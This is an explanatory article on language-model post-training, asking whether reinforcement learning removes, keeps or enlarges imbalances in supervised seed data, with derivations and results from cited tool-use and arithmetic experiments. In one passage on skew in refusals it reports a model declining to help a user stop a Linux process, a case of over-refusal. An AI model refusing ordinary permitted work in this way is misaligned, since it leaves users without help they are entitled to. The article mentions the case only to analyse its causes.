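# Skew in supervised seed data and whether reinforcement learning corrects it

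## The two training stages, and what it means to correct a skew

Developers first pretrain a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of documents. Later stages, called post-training, turn the model into an assistant that answers questions, writes code and declines some requests, mainly through two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers, token by token. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model produce its own answers and makes the ones that score well more likely.

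SFT usually comes first, and its examples, the seed data, seldom have the proportions that the developer wants in the finished model. Half may be mathematics, or most may open with the same cheerful phrase or refuse anything that mentions a weapon. This kind of imbalance is a different fault from noise, and RL acts on the two differently. A common view holds that imbalance matters little because later stages will correct it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, advises that models with several stages still ahead "can recover from some noise" in their SFT data, and that the overall optimization deserves more care than any single stage.

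### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A pretrained model makes a poor assistant. Lambert gives the example of prompting Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model gives the right name but then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline for internet gambling rules and calendar trivia, because web text tends to continue that way. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same base model, gives only the name and the dates in office.

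To get from the one to the other, the developer first collects a dataset $D$ of prompts $x$ with example answers $y$, and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, meaning the model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the example answer. Training goes through every example answer one token at a time and raises the probability that the model gives to the token that comes next. The loss usually excludes the prompts, so the model learns to write answers and not questions.

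Minimising this loss trains the model to reproduce any imbalance in the data. Suppose that among the example answers to some type of question, a fraction $s$ opens with "Certainly" and the rest with "The". If the model opens with "Certainly" with probability $p$, its average loss on that first token is $-s\log p-(1-s)\log(1-p)$, which is lowest when $p=s$. More generally, as Lambert derives, lowering the SFT loss amounts to lowering the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions agree. The loss doesn't distinguish the features that make an answer good from those that happen to accompany them. After a few passes over the data, a real model won't match $s$ exactly, so it is useful to measure the model's behaviour as well as the dataset's contents.

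### Reinforcement learning and its rewards

In RL the developer supplies prompts and a way of scoring, but no example answers. The model samples a complete answer, called a rollout, the scorer assigns it a reward $r(x,y)$, and training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

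The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model from which RL started. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over answers sampled from the current policy. An answer that is ten times as likely as it was under the reference model therefore contributes $\log 10$, or about 2.3. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model and a small one lets the reward move it further. For any given $\beta$, the best possible policy has an exact formula based on the reference model's probabilities.

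Rewards come mainly in two kinds. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a program that compares the final number with the known solution. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), the check compiles and runs each C++ program that the model writes and gives 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. Where no such check exists, developers use preference optimization, in which people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt. A reward model then learns to score answers so that the probability of preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $\sigma(r_a-r_b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and an RL algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the policy against those scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves; a variant, SimPO, also drops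 the reference model. In its basic form, DPO uses a fixed list of pairs, which may include answers that the current model would never write. In this respect it resembles SFT, although it usually comes later in the pipeline.

On tasks with checkable answers, researchers report success as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, its pass@1 on that problem is 10% and its pass@16 is about 81%.

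### Copying against reweighting

SFT trains the model to copy whatever the data contains, while RL changes the probability of what the model already samples, according to reward. An SFT step sums $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the example answers. An RL step sums $A(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the model's own samples, where the advantage $A(y)$ is how much better than expected the answer scored. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) and *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) derive SFT as the special case of RL in which somebody else wrote the answers and every advantage equals one. SFT therefore gives a token that carries the argument the same weight as a filler token, and an example the model has already mastered the same weight as one it cannot yet do.

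How RL sets the advantage is easiest to see in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in most of the controlled experiments on this subject. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question and computes

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose a model gives sixteen answers to a question, four of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the update makes the four correct answers more likely and the twelve wrong ones less likely. If all sixteen are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the question contributes nothing to the update.

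RL can hardly strengthen a behaviour that the seed lacks and the policy rarely samples. If the policy gives a behaviour a probability of one in a thousand, a group of sixteen rollouts will contain it about 1.6% of the time. Researchers use the term "coverage" for whether the policy gives a behaviour enough probability for RL to sample and reinforce it. An inherited habit may also be reward-neutral, meaning that it makes no difference to an answer's score. RL reinforces opening with "Certainly" when the answer is correct and discourages it when the answer is wrong. If the phrase is unrelated to correctness, these effects cancel on average.

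The word "already" in that contrast is slightly too strict. All of a model's answers share the same parameters, so an update that favours one answer can change the probability of others that were never sampled. Still, evidence from inside the models is consistent with reweighting. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) tracked internal features across training checkpoints. RL added relatively few new features and kept reordering the importance of existing ones throughout training, while under SFT the features formed early and then mostly changed in strength.

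### Why RL starts warm

If RL can improve a model using the model's own samples, it might work directly on the pretrained model, without SFT. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried this in January 2025 with a model called R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that RL raised R1-Zero's score from 15.6% to 71.0% on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For the model it released as R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long worked answers it had collected. It did this mainly to avoid the unstable early phase of RL from a base model and to make the reasoning readable. DeepSeek called this step a cold start, though the SFT stage before RL is now more often called a warm start.

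Later comparisons mostly support running SFT before RL. In *Player-1* (2026), which trained a nine-billion-parameter model to play games, a hundred steps of RL raised the success rate in Minecraft from 17.7% to 51.7% for the version warm-started with SFT, but only from 12.7% to 16.7% for the version without it. On search tasks in *ACLArena* (2026), RL without prior SFT lowered the proportion of answers in a valid format, and more answers reached the length limit.

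Papers disagree about how much the warm start has to teach. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on school word problems. It scored 35.0% after RL alone, 60.7% when RL followed SFT on nearly seven thousand full solutions, and 69.3% when RL followed SFT on just eight three-line examples with wrong sums. They concluded that the model learns the form of an answer from SFT and the substance from RL. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training*, found nearly the opposite. With a seven-billion-parameter model and up to 889,000 examples, the amount of SFT data mattered most for the level that RL could eventually reach. The difficulty of the problems may explain some of the disagreement. School word problems take a few steps of arithmetic, which a small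 model can probably work out once it writes in a format that the checker can score. Ding and colleagues also tested on olympiad problems, where there is more to learn from an expert's solution.

Ding and colleagues call SFT followed by RL the industrial standard, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes its own recipe of SFT, then RL, then on-policy distillation as the standard paradigm. In on-policy distillation, the model writes the answers and a stronger model supplies the target probabilities. The order varies. DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT, RL, a second and much larger SFT, and RL again. For three of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the developers applied SFT to a model that had already had RL, so no later RL stage could correct any skew the examples introduced.

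### Where the seed data comes from

In the early recipes, people wrote most of the seed data. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about ten thousand examples, mainly by human writers. Teacher models, whose answers serve as seed data for another model, now write much of it. The coding-competition project fine-tuned its smaller model on 1.2 million solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an Amazon recipe with nine million examples from seventeen public datasets and no new human annotation. Several of those datasets contain answers by other models, including DeepSeek-R1, versions of Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The data can therefore include those models' turns of phrase and refusal habits, which the person who assembled the mixture never chose.

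Supervised examples can also come from a model's own rollouts. For its second SFT stage, DeepSeek sampled several answers per prompt from its RL-trained model and kept only the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. This filter selects for correctness, so it doesn't remove habits that correct and incorrect answers share. Datasets often combine several sources. According to the revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the cold-start examples began as R1-Zero's outputs. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model imitated their rewrites to produce more, and people checked the results.

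### Skew, and its kinds

A skew is a difference between a feature's share in the seed data and the share that the developer wants in the finished model, so the term means little unless that target is stated. For example, the coding-competition project deliberately took more solutions for hard problems than for easy ones. That mixture is imbalanced relative to the pool of problems, but it may be right for winning competitions.

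The share also depends on whether one counts examples or tokens. In the Rufus-Air mixture, mathematics makes up 12.7% of the examples but 29.4% of the tokens that enter the loss, because its solutions are long. General tool-use tasks make up 39.6% of the examples but only 14.2% of those tokens. Chang and colleagues report both shares and regard the token share as the better guide to how much supervision a subject receives. For an opening phrase, counting answers is surely better, because the phrase occurs once per answer regardless of length.

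A skew of task shape is an imbalance in what the examples ask for. DeepSeek's second SFT set had about 805,000 examples, of which 49% were mathematics and 26% were code. General tasks, such as writing and open questions, made up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the tokens, based on DeepSeek's figures for average length.

Seed data can also be skewed in form, which covers the phrasing, format and length of an answer and whether the model calls a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter. DeepSeek deliberately put a skew of this kind in R1's cold-start data. Its staff wanted the reasoning in the first person because users find that more engaging. R1 tends to use "I" in its reasoning, while R1-Zero tended to use "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek adds that such vivid reasoning reflects the company's design choices and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

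A model that refuses too rarely helps with dangerous requests, while one that refuses too often turns away harmless requests that look similar, which is called over-refusal. Lambert reproduces a well-known case from 2023 in which a user asks how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) and the model declines to harm "any other living being". He cautions that training was not the only cause of such replies, because the hidden instructions given to deployed models also contributed. A comparison of refusals before and after RL therefore has to keep those instructions the same.

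For opinions, the difficulty is deciding what the target should be. If nine in ten examples about a disputed policy favor one side, the seed is skewed, but developers may reasonably differ on whether they want an even split, a refusal to take sides, or a definite answer where the facts support one.

The last kind of skew is an omission, where the share in the seed is zero or close to it. DeepSeek's second SFT set averaged 1.0 rounds of conversation per example, and the company acknowledged that this might limit the model in longer exchanges. An omission is an extreme skew, but it raises the problem of coverage. A surplus usually doesn't, because the model still produces plenty of unwanted outputs for RL to discourage and usually some wanted ones to reinforce.

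### Skew, wrong examples and low variety

People often call skew, wrong examples and low variety by one name, bad data. A public library, for example, might fine-tune a model on 100 example answers to visitors' questions. It wants about 30 to be bulleted lists and 70 to be plain prose, but the seed data has 80 lists and 20 prose answers, a skew of about 50 percentage points. Ten of the answers, some lists and some prose, are wrong examples because they give the wrong opening hours. All 80 lists have three bullets and the same closing line, which is low variety.

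Each fault can occur without the others. Correcting the opening hours, or rewriting the lists so that no two resemble each other, would still leave 80 lists. Cutting the lists to the desired 30 would remove the skew in format, but those 30 could still be near copies of each other.

Wrong examples are probably the easiest of these for RL to correct, provided that the reward can detect the error. Misra and colleagues tested this by taking correct solutions to the school word problems and planting one of six kinds of mistake, such as a wrong operator or a forgotten step. In many versions they carried the mistake through to a wrong final answer. With other variations, this made 361 versions of the seed, in which between none and all of the examples were corrupt. After SFT alone, average accuracy (pass@2) fell from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% with wholly corrupt data. After RL, it was about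 60% at every level of corruption, within half a percentage point of the clean seed's average. They used one small model on a task in which every answer has a checkable number, so it would be rash to expect the same for essays. The recovery was also in accuracy, which the reward measured, so we can't infer from it how many of the library's answers would still be lists.

### Four possible results

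Suppose the library trains a second model from a seed with the desired 30 lists, runs the same RL on both models, and counts the lists again. The figures below are invented.

| What happened to the skew | Lists after RL, from the 80% seed | Lists after RL, from the 30% seed |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 31% | 30% |
| Kept | 79% | 31% |
| Enlarged, with the seed deciding the direction | 97% | 8% |
| Enlarged, with the reward deciding the direction | 97% | 96% |

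A skew is removed when the share ends near the target, kept when it stays about where SFT left it, and enlarged when it moves further from the target. One model isn't enough to diagnose an enlargement. The 80% seed ends at 97% in both of the last two rows, and only by comparing the second model can we tell whether RL exaggerated a habit from the seed or the reward scores lists higher. If the reward is the cause, a better-balanced seed would have changed almost nothing. Real results will often fall between the rows, and the shares are then more informative than a label.

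The fourth possible result is a hidden skew, in which the two models reach the same accuracy but still behave differently. A hidden skew is also one that RL has kept or enlarged, so this result overlaps with the others, but it needs its own name because developers usually watch accuracy. In the tool-use experiment in *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models trained from three seeds had final accuracies within 1.5 points of each other but used a tool in 75%, 21% and 5% of their answers.

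### The experiment that tells them apart

Comparing a company's released model with its seed data reveals little about whether RL kept a skew. R1 writes "I" as its cold-start examples did, but it also went through a second SFT stage, with its own style guidelines, and a different reward, so the pronoun has several possible sources. DeepSeek's treatment of mixed languages shows how much the reward alone can matter. Rather than rely on the seed data to prevent mixing, the company added a reward term for the proportion of words in the target language, although this slightly reduced performance.

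A matched-seed experiment rules out these alternatives. The researcher makes two or more seeds that differ in one feature, fine-tunes the same base model on each, applies identical RL, and measures the feature's share in the models' answers before and after RL. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) is a clean example. It uses an invented arithmetic with eleven relabelled numbers, so that the base model will have little prior knowledge to draw on. Some problems ask for the result of a series of operations, and others give the result and ask for the starting number. Both types can be solved forwards, from the first operation on, or backwards, from the last. The researchers built three seeds of 2,048 examples each, one with forward solutions, one with backward solutions and one with an even mixture. Every model then had RL with the same algorithm and settings. For the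 model trained on the mixture, a simple program classified the direction of each solution during RL.

They also varied the RL prompts. As the share of problems suited to forward reasoning rose from 50% to 75% and then 90%, the share of forward solutions from the mixed-seed models rose to match. If models with different seeds had also been trained on different RL prompts, nobody could have told whether the seeds or the prompts had set the final share.

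Holding everything else equal is hard. A seed with more tool calls per example has longer examples unless the researcher shortens something else. Hu and colleagues matched their seeds for total length, but the seeds differed in how much reasoning came before each call as well as in the number of calls. Even a feature that doesn't affect reward can drift by chance during one RL run, so each seed needs several runs; Krishnamurthy and colleagues did three. Researchers also need to sample enough answers. With 1,000 sampled answers and a share near one half, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 80% from 30% but not 31% from 30%.

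Before RL begins, the researcher can also easily compare how often answers with and without the feature earn the reward. If the library model's prose answers give the correct opening hours more often than its lists do, a reward for correct hours will favour prose, even though the reward has no term for format.

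## When reward shifts the balance between seeded habits

Even if the library model's prose answers are more accurate than its lists and so earn more reward, the seed data may have made lists nine times as common. Hu and colleagues, whose tool-use experiment supplied the earlier example of a hidden skew, derive an idealized equation for how the balance between two such habits changes during RL. Its forecast depends heavily on whether RL can correct a habit's mistakes or can only make the habit rarer.

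### The share equation

Take a single question, and let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that the model gives the complete answer $\tau$. The reward $R(\tau)$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $A$ is the model's accuracy on the question, the average of $R$ over its answers. Hu and colleagues imagine an RL step of size $h$ that picks the new distribution $q$ with the highest value of

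$$\sum_\tau q(\tau)R(\tau)-\frac{1}{h}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The KL term here measures the distance from the policy one step earlier, so it only keeps each step small. It isn't the KL penalty of the last section, which this equation leaves out. The best $q$ multiplies the probability of every correct answer by $e^h$, leaves the wrong ones alone, and rescales the total to one. As the steps become very small, this turns into

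$$\frac{dp(\tau)}{dt}=(R(\tau)-A)\,p(\tau),$$

where $t$ is the amount of training.

Now divide the answers into those that show some habit and those that don't. Let $I$ be the habit's share, $C$ the fraction of its answers that are correct, and $D$ the fraction correct among the rest, so that $A=IC+(1-I)D$. Adding up the equation over all answers with the habit gives $dI/dt=I(C-A)$. Substituting for $A$ then gives

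$$\frac{dI}{dt}=I(1-I)(C-D).$$

A habit spreads when its answers succeed more often than the alternative's and recedes when they succeed less often. A reward-neutral habit has $C=D$, so its share stays at the level set by the seed data. The factor $I(1-I)$ is 0.25 at an even split, 0.09 when the habit has 90% of the answers and about 0.01 when it has 99%, so the same gap in success moves an extreme skew much more slowly. The balance between the forward and backward solutions described earlier shifted towards whichever suited the RL problems, as this rule implies.

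The equation for individual answers has an exact solution, $p_t(\tau)\propto p_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)t}$. With enough training the wrong answers vanish, and the correct ones remain in the proportions in which they started. The habit's final share is therefore

$$I_\infty=\frac{I_0C_0}{I_0C_0+(1-I_0)D_0},$$

where every quantity on the right is a starting value. In terms of odds, RL multiplies the habit's starting odds by $C_0/D_0$ and can do no more than that. A developer could get the same distribution without RL, by sampling from the SFT model and throwing away the wrong answers.

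A hypothetical example shows how weak this correction can be. Suppose that 90% of the library model's answers to a question are lists, half of them correct, and 10% are prose, 60% of them correct. Correct lists then make up 45% of all answers, and correct prose makes up 6%. If RL removes every error and keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, the share of lists falls only two percentage points, to about 88%. Even if only 10% of the lists were correct, they would still end with 60% of the answers, because correct lists would have made up 9% of the original answers and correct prose only 6%.

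### Habits shared across questions

The reward stops favouring prose in these examples because $C$ and $D$ change during training. The same dynamics give $dC/dt=C(1-C)$, and likewise for $D$. As wrong lists disappear, the remaining lists become nearly as accurate as the remaining prose. In the 50% against 60% example, the lists are 95% correct and the prose 97% correct by $t=3$, so the two formats receive nearly the same average reward.

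This result requires RL to suppress the wrong lists without suppressing the right ones. That seems plausible with a single question and plenty of training, but a model that sees thousands of different questions, each only once or twice, may learn the cruder rule that lists tend to do worse. If lists stay 10 percentage points less accurate than prose throughout, the log-odds of a list, $\ln\big(I/(1-I)\big)$, fall linearly by 0.1 per unit of time. Starting from a 90% share, lists fall to 50% after $\ln 9/0.1$, or about 22 units, to 10% after 44, and to about 1% after 66.

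This calculation is also an illustration, and it uses the same seed and initial gap as the example that ended at 88%. The only difference is whether each habit's success rate can change. In the single-question case, it rises to 100%, which closes the gap. In the shared-habit case, it stays fixed, so RL can improve accuracy only by changing how often the model uses each habit.

In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) explicitly assume, based on their experiments, that each reasoning pattern's success rate stays fixed during RL. In one experiment, a half-billion-parameter model had to add and subtract a few numbers to reach a target. They sorted its solutions into patterns using a larger language model, then gave the small model the opening of a solution in each pattern and measured how often it finished correctly. After 5,000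 steps of RL, the small model used the most successful pattern much more, but the success rate within each pattern had hardly changed. The rates were only sometimes this stable on their other tasks, so a constant gap between patterns' success rates is an approximation.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with fixed success rates and no KL penalty, the most successful pattern comes to dominate from two kinds of starting point, even if the seed favoured another. This can take a long time when the best pattern starts out rare. In one of their worked cases, it starts at 5% and the second-best at 70%. Their upper bound on the time the best pattern needs to gain a clear lead grows faster than exponentially as its starting share shrinks, though training may take less time than the bound allows. In their experiments on long arithmetic problems, models fine-tuned on different mixtures of solutions either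 converged quickly or stalled before converging.

For a habit to be shared in this way, rewarding one answer has to affect other answers of the same kind. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, provide some evidence that it does. They start from the fact that a model almost never samples the same long answer twice. To a first approximation, an RL update on one answer changes the log-probability of another in proportion to the dot product of the two answers' gradients. Among a seven-billion-parameter model's correct solutions to a standard set of mathematics problems, this product was much more positive for pairs that used the same method than for pairs that used different methods, where it was weak or negative. Their theory treats training on one set of problems as changing which methods the model uses on others.

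Real GRPO also differs from the imagined step. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) recover the same equation as Hu and colleagues when a KL term ties each step to the policy just before it. They find that without this term, GRPO follows a different equation, in which common correct answers crowd out rare correct ones. If two equally correct kinds of answer start at 60% and 40%, the share equation keeps them there, whereas their analysis has GRPO without the term ending with only the first kind. The share equation may therefore understate the final skew in reward-neutral habits, since it predicts that their shares stay the same.

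Plain policy gradients also make an extreme skew harder to reverse. With two habits and a constant gap in success, the speed of change depends on $I^2(1-I)^2$ instead of $I(1-I)$. Starting at 99% rather than 90% roughly doubles the time to parity under the share equation and multiplies it by about eight under the plain gradient.

### Three tool-use seeds under the same RL

Hu and colleagues developed their equation to explain an experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that accepts images. They gave it two tools, one that enlarges part of an image and one that runs Python code. Each of their three seeds had 2,000 examples, of which 1,500 (75%) used a tool. The other 500 did not, and were the same in all three seeds. The seeds were designed to differ in depth, the number of calls per tool-using example, which was one in the Low seed, two or three in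 Medium, and at least four in High.

All three models then went through 32 GRPO updates on the same questions in the same order, with a reward only for the correct final answer. The researchers tested them on 6,431 other questions about charts, diagrams and pictures, once with the tools available and once without.

| Seed and stage | Accuracy with tools available | Accuracy without tools | Answers that used a tool | Calls per tool-using answer |
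|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, after SFT | 59.34% | 59.65% | 67.72% | 1.21 |
| Low, after RL | 67.67% | 67.66% | 75.04% | 1.32 |
| Medium, after SFT | 47.43% | 62.14% | 58.50% | 3.98 |
| Medium, after RL | 67.66% | 70.56% | 20.82% | 3.03 |
| High, after SFT | 43.45% | 63.52% | 50.60% | 5.59 |
| High, after RL | 66.24% | 68.90% | 5.38% | 6.32 |

After RL, the models kept the same order in depth of tool use. The High model still calls a tool on only a few questions, but on those it makes more than six calls on average. So RL largely determined whether the model used tools, but the seed's skew in depth persisted among the answers that used them.

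The accuracy columns suggest that tool use collapsed because it was hurting the High model. After SFT on the High seed, the model scored 20 points lower with tools available than without them on the same questions. It had learned to use tools badly from the seed with the most tool calls, and RL removed most of the harm by eliminating most of the calls. In the Low model, tools made almost no difference to accuracy, and their use rose from 68% to 75%.

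Testing the share equation on these results requires the success rate of tool-using answers, which the paper doesn't tabulate for these models. It can be roughly estimated by assuming that their tool-free answers are about as accurate as their answers with the tools switched off. On that assumption, tool-using answers after SFT were correct about 59% of the time in Low, 37% in Medium and 24% in High, compared with 60%, 62% and 64% for tool-free answers. The single-question formula correctly predicts that tool use falls in Medium and High, but it puts final tool use at 68%, 46% and 28%, while the observed figures are 75%, 21% and 5%. The formula already assumes unlimited training, so more updates wouldn't remove the discrepancy.

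A constant gap fits better. Medium's log-odds of using a tool fell by 1.7 with a starting gap of 0.25, and High's fell by 2.9 with a starting gap of 0.40. Dividing each fall by its gap gives about 7 units of training time for both models, as expected from identical RL. Low had almost no gap and should have stayed at 68%, so its rise needs another explanation, perhaps chance or a small advantage for tools on the training questions. The evidence for this fit is thin because it comes from fitting one free number to two models. The gap also wasn't really constant, since by the same estimate the accuracy of Medium's tool-using answers rose from 37% to 57% during RL.

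The experiment's design also favours the shared-habit case. The RL set has 16,384 questions, and training ran for 32 updates of 512 questions each, so the model saw each training question once. It never saw the test questions, so its change in behaviour on the test must have come from something it learned across questions. In a longer run of 64 updates, the High model's tool use fell from 60% to 0.12%, with no sign of levelling off near the 28% that the single-question formula implies.

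Hu and colleagues warn against treating the success rate of tool-using answers as a measure of the tool's effect. Each model chooses when to use the tool, and if it does so on harder questions, the tool will seem less helpful than it is. The High model's 20-point loss doesn't have this problem, since it comes from comparing performance on the same questions with and without tools.

### Why the High seed taught poor tool use

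The paper attributes this to too little reasoning before each call in the High examples. They averaged 161 tokens of reasoning before a call, compared with 302 in Medium and 623 in Low. A model trained on such examples may learn to run code or enlarge an image without first working out what it needs to know. In one of the paper's examples, the High model mistakes a single product line's revenue for the whole year's total, so its code divides by the wrong number. In the tool-using answers that remained after RL, reasoning before the first call grew from 266 to 385 tokens in High and from 306 to 391 in Medium.

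To test the explanation, Hu and colleagues ranked the High seed's tool-using examples by average reasoning per call and kept the top ones, along with a proportionate number of tool-free examples. This left 320 of the 2,000 examples, containing about a quarter of the training tokens. They trained on the smaller seed four times to keep the total amount of SFT roughly equal, then ran the same RL. Final accuracy rose from 66.24% to 69.75%.

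A random selection of the same size, matched to the filtered seed's mix of data sources, tools, depths and lengths, reached 68.39%. The composition of the examples and their repetition may account for about 2.2 points of the 3.5-point gain, leaving 1.4 for reasoning before calls. A more direct test removed the middle of each stretch of reasoning in a filtered seed of 720 examples and left the questions and tool calls unchanged. This lowered final accuracy from 67.92% to 65.85%. But training on the shortened examples ran for twice as many passes, to equalize the number of reasoning tokens, so that model was also trained on each tool call twice as often.

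They repeated the comparison between the full High seed and the filtered 320-example seed three times. The filtered seed averaged 69.58% and the full one 67.47%, and the filtered seed also led by 1.7 points on a four-billion-parameter model. The main comparison of Low, Medium and High has less support, as it covers one seven-billion-parameter model and 32 updates. High's accuracy had a standard deviation of about one point across repeated runs, so its small deficit against Low and Medium could well be noise. The gap in tool use is far too large to be noise, but the experiment doesn't show that depth alone caused it. The seeds also differ in the share of text taken up by the final reasoning and answer, which is 29% in Low and only 11% in High, not counting the reasoning before each call.

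Filtering the seed did not preserve frequent tool use, at least at first. In the 64-update run, the filtered model's tool use fell from 58% to 3% by the sixteenth update, lower than the unfiltered model's at that point. It then recovered to 19% by the end, while the unfiltered model's nearly disappeared. Neither version of the share equation allows such a reversal, because a habit that starts with the lower success rate never overtakes the alternative. Tool use probably recovered because the filtered model became better at using its tools. After the standard 32 updates, access to tools raised its accuracy by 1.2 points but lowered the unfiltered model's by 2.7. According to a language model judge, the filtered model also interpreted the output of its code correctly more often, in 71% of cases versus 42% on one benchmark.

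To predict whether a wanted habit will survive RL, someone building a seed can compare its success rate after SFT with that of the alternative. This comparison is easy to make before RL begins, and it is a better guide than the number of demonstrations, which predicts survival poorly. The prediction may still be wrong, because RL may improve one habit more than the other.

### Equal scores and equal answers

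Alibaba's Qwen team reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about the warm start. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) advise developers to concentrate on RL, because they expect differences due to the cold-start data to vanish if RL is stable and runs long enough. They fine-tuned three versions of a small experimental Qwen model, each on answers from a different teacher: Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, DeepSeek-R1-0528 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. After the same RL on mathematics, the three versions reached comparable benchmark scores.

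This agrees with the accuracy results in the tool-use experiment, where RL shrank a 16-point difference after SFT to less than 1.5. It doesn't extend to habits, because Zheng and colleagues compared scores, and models with equal scores can behave as differently as the Low and High models did. If one teacher wrote its solutions in numbered steps and another in paragraphs, and both layouts worked equally well, the share equation gives no reason to expect RL to remove the difference. The result is limited even for accuracy. The Qwen team compared only strong teachers, whereas Ding and colleagues varied the amount of SFT data and found that it affected how far RL could go.

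*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) proves that, in a simplified model, RL learns all the correct answers to a question equally. If this also held for RL after SFT, RL would remove any skew between equally correct answers. Under the share equation, by contrast, the skew persists, and in Rad and colleagues' analysis plain GRPO enlarges it.

In their model, each question has $K$ correct answers, and the prompt contains a separate cue for each. All cues are equally frequent. In the SFT data, one answer to each question is common and the other $K-1$ are rare. The learner is a single attention layer, the component that determines which parts of the input a language model uses. After one large gradient step, RL gives every correct answer a probability very close to $1/K$. SFT on the skewed data also gets the training questions right, but it can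 fail on new questions whose only correct answer was rare in that data.

The theorem differs from the share equation because of where RL starts. Hou and colleagues set the trainable weights to zero before RL, just as they do before SFT, so the RL model has never learned from the skewed examples. At zero weights, the $K$ correct answers are equally likely apart from sampling noise in the prompts. They all earn the same reward, so a single step with no KL penalty doesn't favor any of them. The share equation gives the same result from this starting point, since equal starting shares and equal success give equal final shares.

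In their experiments, they likewise ran RL directly on pretrained Qwen models and compared it with SFT as an alternative. With about 138,000 sampled answers, as many as RL had used, SFT did as well as RL on reasoning tasks outside mathematics, and SFT on a good mixture of sources did better. They attribute part of the benefit of more data to the rare solution methods that a larger set contains. Neither the theorem nor these experiments cover RL that starts from skewed SFT weights, so they can't show whether RL evens out a skew that SFT has already put into the model.

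## What the seed must contain for RL to choose from

Under the share equation, a habit that starts with no share of the answers never gains any, however well it would have scored. Language models seldom give anything a probability of exactly zero, so whether RL can correct an omission from the seed depends on how rarely the model produces the missing behaviour on the RL prompts, and on whether easier successes can lead the model to it.

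### The chance of sampling a rare behaviour

Suppose the policy shows some behaviour with probability $q$ on a given prompt. One rollout misses it with probability $1-q$, and $n$ independent rollouts all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. The chance that a group of $n$ rollouts contains the behaviour at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If each sample has probability $q$ of showing a behaviour, the chance that a group of eight samples contains it at least once is 57% when $q=0.1$, 7.7% when $q=0.01$ and 0.08% when $q=0.0001$. In the last case, on average, only about one group in 1,250 would contain the behaviour during RL.

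An answer that wasn't sampled in the group adds nothing to the GRPO update. Its probability can still change because it shares parameters with the sampled answers, but that change doesn't depend on whether the answer is any good.

GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success once it is sampled. A single correct answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of about 2.65, while each of four correct answers gets only 1. The hard part is sampling the first few successes, so $q$ has to be the probability that an answer both shows the behaviour and is correct. If a behaviour appears in 1% of answers and works half the time, only 3.9% of groups of eight will contain a correct answer that shows it. When the behaviour fails in a group where another answer succeeds, the update makes it even rarer.

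### One strategy or two

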